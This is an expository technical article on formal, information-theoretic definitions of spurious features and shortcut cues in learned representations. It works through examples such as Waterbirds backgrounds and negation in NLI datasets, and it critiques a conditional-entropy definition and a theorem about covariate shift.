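# Formal definitions of spurious features in learned representations

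## Shortcut cues and the information measures used to define them

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign labels to inputs, such as "cow" to a photograph or "contradiction" to a pair of sentences. It can learn to rely on properties of the input that have little to do with the task but correlate with the labels in the examples. Researchers call these properties spurious features. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. A shortcut cue is the property such a rule relies on, one that is easy to detect and predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Several groups have tried to define this idea formally. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under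 Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) bases its definition on information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty.

### Three cues

The standard example of a shortcut cue is the grass in photographs of cows. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran three photographs of cows through a commercial image-labelling service. For a cow on a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal, and for another cow by the sea they included "mammal" but not "cow". The three photographs are only a demonstration, and the paper contains no experiment on telling cows from camels, although later authors often cite it for one.

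The measurements in the same paper come from camera traps, which are motion-triggered wildlife cameras fixed in one spot. A network trained on pictures from ten locations mislabelled 19% of new pictures from those locations and 41% of pictures from other locations in the same region. The background probably doesn't explain all of this difference. When Beery and colleagues cropped each picture to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%, so error still more than doubled at new locations. However, the cropped pictures still contained the lighting and a little of the scenery.

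Nobody controls what stands behind a cow in a found photograph. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore built a dataset, Waterbirds, in which they chose the background themselves. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new scenes, so that 95% of the training waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. The task is to say which kind of bird the picture shows. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give the resulting counts for the 4,795 training images:

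| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The third cue, negation, comes from text. In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral). The large datasets for this task, SNLI and MultiNLI, come from crowd workers who read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Negating something is a quick way to write a contradiction. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, one worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are strong indicators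 of the contradiction label. They also trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI correctly, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label. Negation accounts for only part of this accuracy, since vague words and sentence length also help predict the label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) analyses data in which every hypothesis containing "nobody is" is labelled a contradiction.

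Large language models now perform strongly on natural language inference, as *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) notes, so the negation cue is best treated as a property of the datasets and models of that period. Image models have had more trouble with backgrounds, which are only one of many visual cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 types of spurious correlation from mistakes that GPT-4o made on real photographs. The best of 15 vision-language models tested in mid-2025 answered 37.1% of the resulting questions correctly, though a benchmark built from one model's errors is bound to be hard for similar models.

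### How a cue can sit inside a model unseen

A neural network computes its answer in stages. The numbers it produces at some late stage make up its representation of the input, written T(X), and a final stage, the head, turns those numbers into a label. Accuracy tests check only the label that comes out at the end. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, shows with a very short construction how much this leaves open. Take a representation h(x) and a head c. Append any extra fact q(x) about the input, say the background, and let the new head ignore it:

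new representation = (h(x), q(x)), new head(u, v) = c(u)

The two models make the same prediction on every input, so no accuracy test can distinguish them, but one model's representation now explicitly contains the background. Sevetlidis tried this on OfficeHome, a set of object pictures in several visual styles, by appending the style label to the representation. The accuracy of a second classifier that predicted style from the representation rose from 67% to 100%, while the object predictions did not change.

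That construction shows only that this is possible, because a person added the extra fact by hand. Trained networks also retain such facts on their own. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks to name the shape, texture or colour of synthetic objects while the other two properties varied independently of the label. Training partly suppressed the irrelevant properties, but a linear classifier could still recover them from the upper layers at rates above chance. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, studied CLIP and SigLIP 2, two widely used models that match images with text. For 300,000 composite images, they computed the representations of the object alone, the background alone, and the object pasted onto the background. They then measured how closely the composite's representation matched the sum of the other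 two, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in direction. SigLIP 2 averaged 0.91 and CLIP 0.82, against 0.72 to 0.75 for networks of the same size trained on labelled images. So CLIP and SigLIP 2 represent the background as a nearly separate component.

The head may not use that ingredient. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a representation can encode information that later computation never accesses. A definition of spurious features therefore has to specify whether it concerns the information in a representation or the model's use of that information.

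### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory uses bits to measure how much information a representation holds about a cue. One bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

**Entropy** is the average uncertainty in a variable Y, computed as H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads 95% of the time has an entropy of 0.95 × 0.07 + 0.05 × 4.32 ≈ 0.29 bits because its outcome is easier to predict.

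**Conditional entropy**, H(Y|A), is the average uncertainty left in Y once A is known. Suppose Y is the result of a fair coin flip and A is a friend's report of it, which is correct 95% of the time. Whichever result the friend reports, it has a 95% chance of being right, so H(Y|A) ≈ 0.29 bits. Conditional entropy is zero exactly when A determines Y.

**Mutual information** is the amount of uncertainty about Y that A removes, I(Y;A) = H(Y) − H(Y|A). The friend's report provides 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. The measure is symmetric, I(Y;A) = I(A;Y), and is zero exactly when Y and A are independent.

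**Conditional mutual information**, I(Y;A|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|A,C), is the number of bits A adds about Y when C is already known. If C is a video of the toss, it determines Y, so both terms are zero and a report that gives 0.71 bits by itself adds 0 − 0 = 0 bits. Knowing C can also make A more informative. If A and C are independent fair coins and Y records whether they match, A alone gives no information about Y, but A and C together determine it, so I(Y;A|C) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

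In the Waterbirds training set, the label has an entropy of 0.78 bits (less than 1 because landbirds outnumber waterbirds), and 0.24 bits remain once the background is known. The mutual information between background and label is therefore about 0.54 bits, out of the 0.78 a classifier needs to determine the label. Sagawa and colleagues placed half of each kind of bird on each background in the test set, which makes background and label independent and their mutual information exactly zero. The background is as visible in the test pictures as in the training pictures, but how informative it is about the label depends entirely on the distribution.

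### Sufficient and minimal sufficient statistics

A statistic here is any function of the input X, such as a representation T(X). Zhou and colleagues start from the common view that a good representation should be sufficient for the label and minimal. T(X) is sufficient if, once it is known, the rest of the input gives no further information about the label, so p(y|t,x) = p(y|t). A sufficient statistic is minimal if it can be computed from any other sufficient statistic. A minimal sufficient statistic is therefore the most compressed function of the input that keeps all of the input's information about the label.

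Consider a world with four equally common photographs, in which the labels are slightly noisy because some pictures are blurred.

| Input | Probability | Chance of the label "cow" | Group in the minimal sufficient statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow shape, pasture | 1/4 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Cow shape, sand | 1/4 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Camel shape, pasture | 1/4 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Camel shape, sand | 1/4 | 0.1 | 2 |

A representation that keeps all four inputs apart is sufficient. It holds 2 bits about the input, of which 0.53 concern the label (1 bit of label uncertainty minus the 0.47 bits that remain because of blur). Merging the two cow-shaped inputs into one group loses no information about the label, because the probability of "cow" is 0.9 whatever the background. The same is true of the two camel-shaped inputs. The resulting two-group representation still holds 0.53 bits about the label but only 1 bit about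 the input.

Merging the inputs by background instead removes all information about the label, because each group then averages a 0.9 and a 0.1, and the probability of "cow" is 0.5 in both. In general, a statistic is not sufficient if it merges inputs with different label probabilities, and it is not minimal if it separates inputs with the same label probabilities. The minimal sufficient statistic therefore groups two inputs together exactly when their label probabilities are equal, regardless of how the groups are named.

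Zhou and colleagues describe learning such a statistic, "loosely speaking", as making I(T(X);Y) as large as possible and I(X;T(X)) as small as possible. Good predictions are evidence only that I(T(X);Y) is large. With a suitable head, the four-way representation predicts just as well as the two-way one. Sevetlidis constructs this case, in which the representation is sufficient and accurate but also encodes the background, which the prediction doesn't need.

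### Training distributions, groups and worst-group accuracy

The training distribution is the distribution from which the training examples come, including any biases in how they were collected. One such bias is covariate shift, in which some inputs become more or less common while the label probabilities for each input stay the same. Suppose that photographers in the four-picture world mostly find cows on pasture and camels on sand, so that those two inputs now have probability 0.475 each and the other two 0.025 each. The third column of the table does not change. But the chance of "cow" among pasture pictures is now 0.86, and the background carries 0.42 bits of information about the label, up from zero.

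The usual way of testing a classifier cannot expose its reliance on a shortcut cue. Researchers shuffle their data and set some aside for testing, so the test pictures have the same bias as the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where each shape always appeared in the same corners. Rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels would all pass a test on similar pictures. The network had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved.

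Sagawa and colleagues look for such failures by splitting the data into groups, each a combination of a label and an attribute, such as "waterbird on land". Waterbirds has four groups, and MultiNLI has six if one crosses its three labels with the presence or absence of a negation word. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. It can reveal a total failure on one group that average accuracy would hide. A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the Waterbirds training images right but misclassify all 56 images of waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2% of the data.

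Real networks fall in between. A standard network trained by Sagawa and colleagues reached 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds and 60.0% on its worst group, and a language model of the time reached 82.5% and 65.7% on MultiNLI. A model can also show this gap without being trained on the skewed data. Roder and Schweighofer tested Qwen3-VL, a recent vision-language model, on Waterbirds without training it on the dataset and instructed it to ignore the background. It scored 86.5% overall and 70.6% on its worst group. Worst-group accuracy does not identify the cause of errors, so some of that gap may come from birds that are hard to identify against any background.

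### The older meaning of "spurious"

In statistics, a spurious correlation is an association without causation, arising by chance or because a third variable drives both of the others. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, but changing the tide would not brighten the sky. The correlation is still stable, so moonlight might predict tides reasonably well. Machine-learning researchers usually care more about this stability. The current survey of the field, *The Clever Hans Mirage* by Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), calls features and their correlations spurious because they "tend to change with shifts in real-world data distributions", and the correlation between tides and moonlight is not spurious by that standard.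 Bell and Wang found very few machine-learning papers that rely on a formal causal definition; most judge a correlation by its relevance, its generality, its likeness to human reasoning or the harm it does. An earlier version of the survey, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), gives a formal definition that requires the spurious attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label. This must refer to a distribution other than the training data, because the background in the Waterbirds training data supplies more than two thirds of the information needed to predict the label. Zhou and colleagues supply such a distribution, a hypothetical ideal in which every combination of label and spurious attribute is equally common.

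## The definition relative to an ideal representation

Zhou and colleagues define spurious features by comparing a model's learned representation with the minimal sufficient statistic for an unbiased world. The learned representation contains spurious features if it holds any information that this statistic does not determine.

### The ideal distribution

The construction begins with a set 𝒜 of all possible combinations of spurious variables, "both observable and hypothetical". For photographs of cows and camels, one member of 𝒜 might be "pasture, at dusk, from a low angle", and the set includes combinations that nobody has ever photographed. Each combination a and label y have their own distribution of inputs, p(X|y,a), such as photographs of cows on sand at dusk. The ideal distribution is the mixture of all of these with equal weights:

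p_ideal(x, y) = Σ_a p(x|y,a) / (|𝒜| × |𝒴|)

Here |𝒜| is the number of attribute combinations and |𝒴| is the number of labels. To draw an example, one picks a label at random, picks a combination of attributes at random and independently of the label, and then takes a photograph that fits both. The attributes therefore carry no information about the label.

With two animals and two backgrounds, each of the four pairings has weight 1/4. Ten two-valued attributes and two labels give 2,048 combinations, and a real collection would have no photographs for many of them. Zhou and colleagues assume that the ideal distribution exists but say it is not accessible in practice. Equal weights also require a finite list of combinations (or a bounded range), because an infinite list has no uniform distribution.

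The idea of including hypothetical conditions comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which considers all possible conditions under which someone might collect data about a system. The paper compares this to the philosophical doctrine that possible worlds are real, and gives the example of an environment in which the Sun is switched off. It seeks a predictor that minimizes error in the worst environment. Zhou and colleagues instead average the conditions into one distribution. This distribution has its own minimal sufficient statistic, and one can compute entropies under it.

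The exact weights often matter less than whether every case has some weight. In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use a distribution similar to the ideal one. The label is independent of a nuisance variable, such as the background, but each background is as common as it was in training. Their results also hold for other background frequencies, as long as no background has probability zero.

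Stating the ideal distribution explicitly is an improvement on common practice. Bell and Wang found that researchers who call a correlation spurious because it fails to generalize rarely specify the distributions to which it should generalize. With an explicit ideal distribution, two people who disagree about whether a background is spurious can trace the disagreement to whether backgrounds belong in 𝒜. But somebody still has to decide which attributes of the world are spurious before applying the definition, which only extends that judgement to a model's internal variables.

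### The conditional-entropy test

The robust representation T(X) is the minimal sufficient statistic under the ideal distribution. Zhou and colleagues call it "a good candidate" for the robust features of a task. Another representation T′(X) contains spurious features if

H_ideal(T′(X) | T(X)) > 0

where the subscript means that the entropy is computed under the ideal distribution. Both representations are deterministic functions of the input, so the conditional entropy is zero exactly when one can compute T′ from T. It is positive when T′ separates some inputs that T merges.

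A small example shows how this works. Let S be the shape of the animal (cow or camel) and A the background (pasture or sand), and suppose that the shape fixes the label, with no blurred pictures or labelling mistakes. Under the ideal distribution, the four combinations of shape and background each have probability 1/4. The probability of "cow" is 1 for both cow-shaped inputs and 0 for both camel-shaped inputs, so the minimal sufficient statistic merges the backgrounds and T is simply S. Once the shape is known, the background is still a fair coin toss:

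H_ideal(A|S) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit

Background is therefore spurious. The same calculation for several other representations gives the following.

| Representation T′ | Bits not determined by S | Contains spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | No |
| Shape | 0 | No |
| Two copies of the shape | 0 | No |
| Whether the picture shows a cow on pasture | 0.5 | Yes |
| Background | 1 | Yes |
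| Shape and background | 1 | Yes |

The value is 0.5 because the answer to "is this a cow on pasture?" is always no for a camel (0 bits) and equally likely to be yes or no for a cow (1 bit). A constant passes the test even though it is useless, because the test detects surplus information but not missing information.

The last row matters most for trained networks. If the head ignores A, as in Sevetlidis's construction, the model labels every animal correctly on every background, but its representation still contains 1 bit of spurious information. So the definition depends only on what the representation contains, whether or not the model uses it. Zhou and colleagues' wording is consistent with this, since they write that a classifier using such features "can suffer from the risk" of learning spurious correlations. They then use the definition to study which features a model learns from biased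 data, beginning with a theorem about covariate shift.

If the result is zero, one can compute T′ from T. In this example, that means T′ does not encode the background, so no head trained on T′ can exploit it. A positive result is much harder to interpret.

### Camera noise

The label Y enters the inequality only through T. Suppose a camera leaves a faint pattern of grain N in each picture, unrelated to the animal, the background or anything else. A representation that records the grain has H_ideal(N|S) = H(N) > 0, so the grain is a spurious feature under the definition. But if the grain is also unrelated to the label in the training data, a model gains nothing by relying on it, so it is neither a shortcut cue nor a spurious correlation.

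Image models hold information of this kind. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 image encoders. They compressed, sharpened or resized pictures by random amounts and trained a linear classifier to recover the amount from the representation. There were six possible levels of compression, three of sharpening and three of resizing. For models trained to match images with text, accuracy could exceed 80% on all three kinds of change. The researchers also tried to recover the camera's maker, after masking the central 95% of each photograph so that its subject would not reveal the answer. For every image-text model, accuracy among nine makers exceeded 20%, compared with 11% by chance.

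These traces could help or harm a classifier depending on how they lined up with the labels. To control this, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, defined 22 JPEG compression settings and assigned one to each class in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then recompressed every training picture, using the setting of its class with some fixed probability and a random setting otherwise. When compression was independent of the class, the setting could be predicted from the trained network's representation at a rate close to chance. As the correlation grew, the predictions became more accurate. With a strong correlation, the network also became worse at classifying ordinary pictures but better at classifying test pictures compressed according to the same scheme, as one would expect of a network relying on a shortcut cue.

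The near-chance result weakens the objection somewhat. If training removes most traces unrelated to the label, harmless noise will be a smaller part of what the definition captures than the grain example suggests. But a linear classifier can fail to recover a trace even when the conditional entropy isn't zero. The amount of resizing, the camera's maker and its aperture also became easier to recover from the networks trained on correlated compression, although the researchers had not tied these to the labels (ImageNet may contain some such correlations of its own). For Stojnić and colleagues, the harm depends on how stable a correlation is. The conditional entropy under the ideal distribution cannot measure this stability, because it doesn't depend on the training data once the representation is fixed.

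### When the label is certain

A more serious problem is that T can be equivalent to the label. Suppose the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and every picture has one correct label. The probability of "waterbird" is then 1 for every picture of a waterbird and 0 for every other picture, so T, the minimal sufficient statistic, only sorts the pictures into those two groups.

Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, found the same collapse in the information bottleneck, a method for finding a variable that has much information about the label and little about the input. When the input determines the label, a copy of the label is optimal however the two aims are weighted. They believe many if not most real classification problems are like this, with exceptions such as tasks on which human labellers disagree.

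In such problems the test becomes H_ideal(T′|Y) > 0, and everything that varies within a class is spurious. Take beak length. Suppose that half of all waterbirds have long beaks and that no landbird does. Beak length is a coin toss among waterbirds and fixed among landbirds, so

H_ideal(beak|Y) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 bits

and beak length is a spurious feature. Yet a long beak proves that the bird is a waterbird, on any background and in any light. Under the ideal distribution, beak length provides 0.31 bits of information about the label, while the background provides none.

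The size of the conditional entropy doesn't help separate the two cases. Suppose each class consists of eight equally common species. A representation that records the species determines the label completely, but it has 3 bits of spurious information under the definition, because it takes three bits to specify which of eight species a bird belongs to. The background has only 1 bit, even though it is useless for classification.

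T carries somewhat more information when labels are uncertain. With two classes, T is a single number, the probability that the label is "waterbird" given the picture. This probability can differ between a clear picture and a blurred one, but it is the same for a bird recognizable by its beak and one equally recognizable by its feet, so most variation within a class remains spurious.

Uncertainty also creates an error in the opposite direction. In the earlier example with blurred pictures, a cow-shaped animal had a 0.9 chance of the label "cow" on either background. Suppose instead that sand makes shapes very slightly harder to recognize, so that the four probabilities under the ideal distribution are as follows.

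| Input | Chance of the label "cow" |
|---|---|
| Cow shape, pasture | 0.90 |
| Cow shape, sand | 0.89 |
| Camel shape, pasture | 0.10 |
| Camel shape, sand | 0.11 |

No two of these are equal, so the minimal sufficient statistic distinguishes all four inputs. T now determines the background, so H_ideal(A|T) drops from 1 bit to 0. A difference of one percentage point is therefore enough to make the background no longer spurious.

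The background affects how confident one should be even in an unbiased world, so a defender of the definition could accept that the best predictor uses it. But Puli and colleagues show that such a predictor can fail on new data. Their example has two measured features, the label minus the nuisance and the label plus the nuisance, each with some noise added. When label and nuisance are independent, the best predictor uses both features. If the nuisance tends to be about twice the label in new data, however, label minus nuisance falls as the label rises, which reverses the relationship the predictor relies on. They prove that the best possible predictor under independence can do worse on new data than one that ignores the input entirely.

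Puli and colleagues therefore also require that, under their randomized distribution, the nuisance gives no further information about the label once the representation is known. The sum of the two features meets this condition because the nuisance cancels out. Without a condition like this, the robust representation of Zhou and colleagues is guaranteed to ignore the spurious attributes only if those attributes and the label leave separate traces in the input.

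### Redundant features and the negation example

Zhou and colleagues say in a footnote that T′ must contain more than redundant features, since otherwise the conditional entropy would be zero. This rules out a T′ whose only surplus is a second copy of the shape or any other quantity computed from T. It doesn't rule out a T′ that includes beak length, because nobody can work out the length of a bird's beak from the word "waterbird".

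*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) instead defines two properties separately. A representation is non-spurious if it captures features that can cause the label, meaning that adding such a feature to an image without it would change the label. A dog's face is such a feature, but grass is not. A representation is efficient if it captures only essential features and nothing redundant. Under these definitions, a representation can be inefficient without being spurious, which seems the natural way to describe the eight-species case. The test of Zhou and colleagues has only one threshold, so it does not distinguish a representation that crosses it through inefficiency from one that crosses it by recording grass.

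The paper's own examples show a difficulty with the definition, although the one from image classification applies the formula correctly. The label there is "contains a horse", and knowing it does not let one predict the background with certainty, because the horse could be on a race track or a beach.

In the example from natural language inference, Zhou and colleagues argue that negation is spurious "given the meaning of a sentence (robust features)", because "Don't worry." and "Be calm." mean the same and only the first contains a negation. But the robust representation T is the minimal sufficient statistic for a label with three values, not the meaning of a sentence. If each pair of sentences has one correct label, T records only whether the pair is an entailment, a contradiction or neutral. Many hypotheses with different meanings contradict any given premise, so T doesn't determine the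 meaning of the hypothesis either. The definition as written would therefore make that meaning a spurious feature, along with the hypothesis's negation words.

The argument about negation is still reasonable if one conditions on meaning (leaving aside that a model may need the word "not" to work out the meaning). But by conditioning on meaning, Zhou and colleagues replace the minimal sufficient statistic with something they consider a legitimate basis for the decision, and so use a different definition from the one in the formula.

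### The definition as a measure of surplus

The best reply to these objections is that the formula measures departure from a minimal representation, and that any departure is a potential weakness. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, supply the theory behind this. They call a variable a nuisance if it affects the input but is independent of the label. For a representation Z that is sufficient for the label, they prove that the information it holds about any nuisance n satisfies

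I(Z;n) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y)

The right-hand side is the information that Z contains about the input beyond what the label requires. When the input determines the label, the two sides are equal for some nuisance. In that case, a sufficient representation is as insensitive to nuisances as possible if and only if it is minimal.

In the bird example, even beak length and species carry information that can become a shortcut. Recording which of sixteen equally common species a bird belongs to takes 4 bits, and the label takes 1, which leaves a surplus of 3 bits. If the species in each class are numbered from 1 to 8, the corresponding nuisance is this number, which is independent of whether a bird is a waterbird. But if a biased collection contains only waterbirds numbered 1 to 4 and landbirds numbered 5 to 8, the number predicts the label perfectly in that collection, and a model that learned to rely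 on it would fail on all the missing species. Any surplus can become a shortcut cue in some biased dataset, so the conditional entropy measures how exposed a representation is to biases in general.

This is a good account of what the formula measures, but it means "spurious" is the wrong name for that quantity. Other researchers had already given it more neutral names. Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, split the information a representation holds about the input into a predictive part, I(Y;Z), and a "superfluous" part, I(X;Z|Y). For a representation that is a function of the input, the superfluous part is H(Z|Y), because the input leaves no uncertainty about Z. When the input also determines the label, this equals the conditional entropy of Zhou and colleagues. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) calls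 H(Z|Y) the reverse decoder uncertainty.

The reply also doesn't solve the practical problem. A network that recognizes waterbirds by their beaks, feet and plumage has to represent those features before it reaches a decision, so its intermediate layers contain surplus information by this standard even if it has never encoded a background. An auditor therefore can't determine from a positive conditional entropy alone whether the network has stored backgrounds or beaks.

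### Two repairs

One fix is to condition on declared core features C instead of T, so that the test becomes H_ideal(T′|C) > 0. If C is the whole visible bird, beak length and species have zero entropy given C and are no longer spurious, while the background still has one full bit. For negation, C would be the meaning of the sentences, as in Zhou and colleagues' own argument. *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Hamman et al., 2024) starts from such a split, with the foreground of an image as core and the background as spurious. This approach requires someone to choose the core features as well as the attributes in 𝒜, and if they leave the feet out of C, the feet become spurious.

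Conditioning on core features doesn't exclude camera noise, because a bird's body doesn't determine the grain of the picture. To exclude it, one can require the feature to depend on the label in the training data. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) uses the simplest form of this requirement, defining a feature as spurious if it is correlated with the label in the training data but not in the test data. The following table applies the original definition and each repair to single features, with the ideal distribution as the test data.

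| Feature | Original definition | Declared core (the whole bird) | Correlated with the label in training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious |
| Beak length | Spurious | Not spurious | Not spurious |
| Camera trace unrelated to the label | Spurious | Spurious | Not spurious |
| Camera trace tied to the label in training | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious |

The last column matches intuition in every row, but only because the ideal distribution removes the correlation completely, which real test data seldom do. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine one collection in which 80% of the cows stand on green pasture and another in which 90% do. Background and label are correlated in both, so if one collection were used for training and the other for testing, the background would not be spurious under this definition. Arjovsky and colleagues count it as spurious because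 the strength of the correlation varies.

Requiring a correlation with the label also works poorly for whole representations, as opposed to single features. Suppose a representation holds the entire bird plus some harmless grain. It correlates with the label because it includes the bird, and the bird does not determine the grain, so the representation would fail both tests without containing a shortcut cue. The correlation requirement has to apply to the part of the representation that goes beyond the core.

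Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, combine the repairs in a definition that splits the input into core and spurious parts. Once the core part is known, the spurious part must add information about the target in training but not in deployment. This excludes harmless grain, which adds no such information in training, and beak length, which belongs to the core.

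Their application is unusual because the task determines much of what is irrelevant. They train models to predict which of several optimization algorithms will do best on a problem, using features computed from the values of the function to be minimized. Some of these algorithms use only the order of the values, so stretching the scale without changing the order does not affect their behavior. A feature that changes under stretching therefore contains information these algorithms never use. For a pair of such algorithms, a model using all the features explained 85% of the variation in performance on ordinary test problems and 23% on stretched ones, although the correct answers were the same. A model using only the features that stretching leaves unchanged explained 45% on both.

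Few tasks have such a clean test for irrelevant information, and there is no comparable test for birds or sentences. The combined definition also gives an awkward result in the noiseless example of cows and camels. The shape determines the label, so the background adds no information once the shape is known and would not count as spurious, even if every cow in the training data stood on pasture and every camel on sand.

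## Why training on biased data yields spurious features

When every cow in the training data stands on pasture and every camel on sand, shape and background predict the label equally well. Zhou and colleagues analyse such cases by supposing that a model learns a minimal sufficient statistic of its training data exactly. They assume the training distribution differs from the ideal one only by covariate shift, which leaves each input's label probabilities unchanged.

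### The theorem and its corollary

Let T_ideal be the robust representation, and let T_train be the minimal sufficient statistic under the training distribution. The theorem states that under covariate shift alone,

H_train(T_train(X) | T_ideal(X)) = 0

This means that one can compute T_train from T_ideal on the training distribution. The proof has three steps.

1. T_ideal puts two inputs in the same group only if they have the same label probabilities under the ideal distribution. Covariate shift leaves these probabilities alone, so the inputs in each group still agree with one another in training.
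2. The training distribution may give the inputs in a group different weights, but an average of equal numbers is the same under any weights. Knowing the group is therefore as informative about the label as knowing the input itself, which makes T_ideal a sufficient statistic in training too.
3. By definition, one can compute a minimal sufficient statistic from any other sufficient statistic. T_train is minimal in training and T_ideal is sufficient there, so T_train is a function of T_ideal.

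In the earlier example with blurred pictures, a cow-shaped animal had a 0.9 chance of the label "cow" on either background, so the average for cow-shaped animals is still 0.9 if pasture pictures outnumber sand pictures by 19 to 1.

The reverse also holds on training inputs. Both statistics group inputs by their label probabilities, which are the same under both distributions, so the groups are the same. Zhou and colleagues allow that T_train may hold less information than T_ideal and so miss robust features. For exact minimal sufficient statistics, this can happen only on inputs that never occur in training.

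The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that have some chance of occurring. By the corollary, if the training distribution has the same support as the ideal one, T_train is also the minimal sufficient statistic under the ideal distribution, because agreement on all training inputs is then agreement on all inputs. This holds however rare some of the inputs are. If shape determines the label, and one cow in a thousand stands on sand and one camel in a thousand on pasture, the exact statistic still ignores the background.

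Zhou and colleagues point out that real datasets don't satisfy this condition because they contain only a limited set of inputs. Many group-based training methods reweight the data, which can increase the influence of rare combinations but can't add missing ones.

### When the background always matches the label

Suppose half of the training examples are cows on pasture and the other half are camels on sand. The shape S then determines the background A in training, so H_train(A|S) = 0, while H_ideal(A|S) is still 1 bit.

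A statistic for this training distribution needs only to separate two inputs and can assign any value to the two missing combinations, so several different functions of the input are equally good. The following table lists every such function that takes two values. For each function, it also gives the accuracy, under the ideal distribution, of a classifier that learned from the training data which label to assign to each value.

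| Statistic | Label for a cow on sand | Label for a camel on pasture | H_train given S | H_ideal given S | Accuracy under the ideal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Cow | Camel | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Whether it is a cow on pasture | Camel | Camel | 0 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Whether it is a camel on sand | Cow | Cow | 0 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Background | Camel | Cow | 0 | 1 | 50% |

All four are minimal sufficient statistics of the training distribution, and the theorem holds for each, so it cannot rule out a model that has learned only the background.

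*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) proves a related limit for linear classifiers. In its setting, core features have the same relationship to the label in every environment. If these features can take values in new environments that they never took in training, no algorithm can guarantee good performance there. This is again because many boundaries separate the training examples equally well, and any of them could have generated the labels. Linear regression doesn't need training to cover the new values, because under the paper's assumptions the training data can determine the slope of the line, which applies at any value.

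### Two experiments with missing inputs

Zhou and colleagues tested these failures on an artificial task in which they knew the correct rule. Each input is a sequence of three to six chunks, and each chunk consists of a few random letters between two whole numbers from 1 to 10. A chunk's value is the second number minus the first, or zero if the result is negative. So "3 kqz 8" has a value of 5 and "9 bmt 4" has a value of 0. The label is the last digit of the sum of these values. The model was a small LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward.

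In the first experiment, the second number in the last chunk of every training sequence was larger than the first. The network labelled 99.93% of similar test sequences correctly, but only 14.68% of sequences in which the last chunk's second number was no larger than the first. It had evidently not applied the "otherwise zero" rule to the last chunk, although it had needed that rule for all the other chunks. On the latter sequences, a network that always subtracted in the last chunk would be right only when the two numbers were equal. If all such pairs are equally likely, the numbers are equal in 10 of 55 cases, or 18%, which is not far from the observed score.

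In the second experiment, the researchers planted a letter pattern, such as "a b", in one chunk of every training sequence, and the value of that chunk alone equalled the label. The network could therefore find the marked chunk and ignore the others. Its accuracy was 100% on sequences with the pattern and 10.26% on sequences with random letters, about what guessing among ten labels would give.

Zhou and colleagues describe the first network as missing a robust feature and the second as learning a spurious one, but under their own definition both networks' answers contain spurious information. The correct rule determines the label, so T_ideal is equivalent to the label, and each network gives different answers to new sequences with the same label. In both experiments the labelling rule stayed the same and the training data lacked some inputs, which is the case the corollary excludes.

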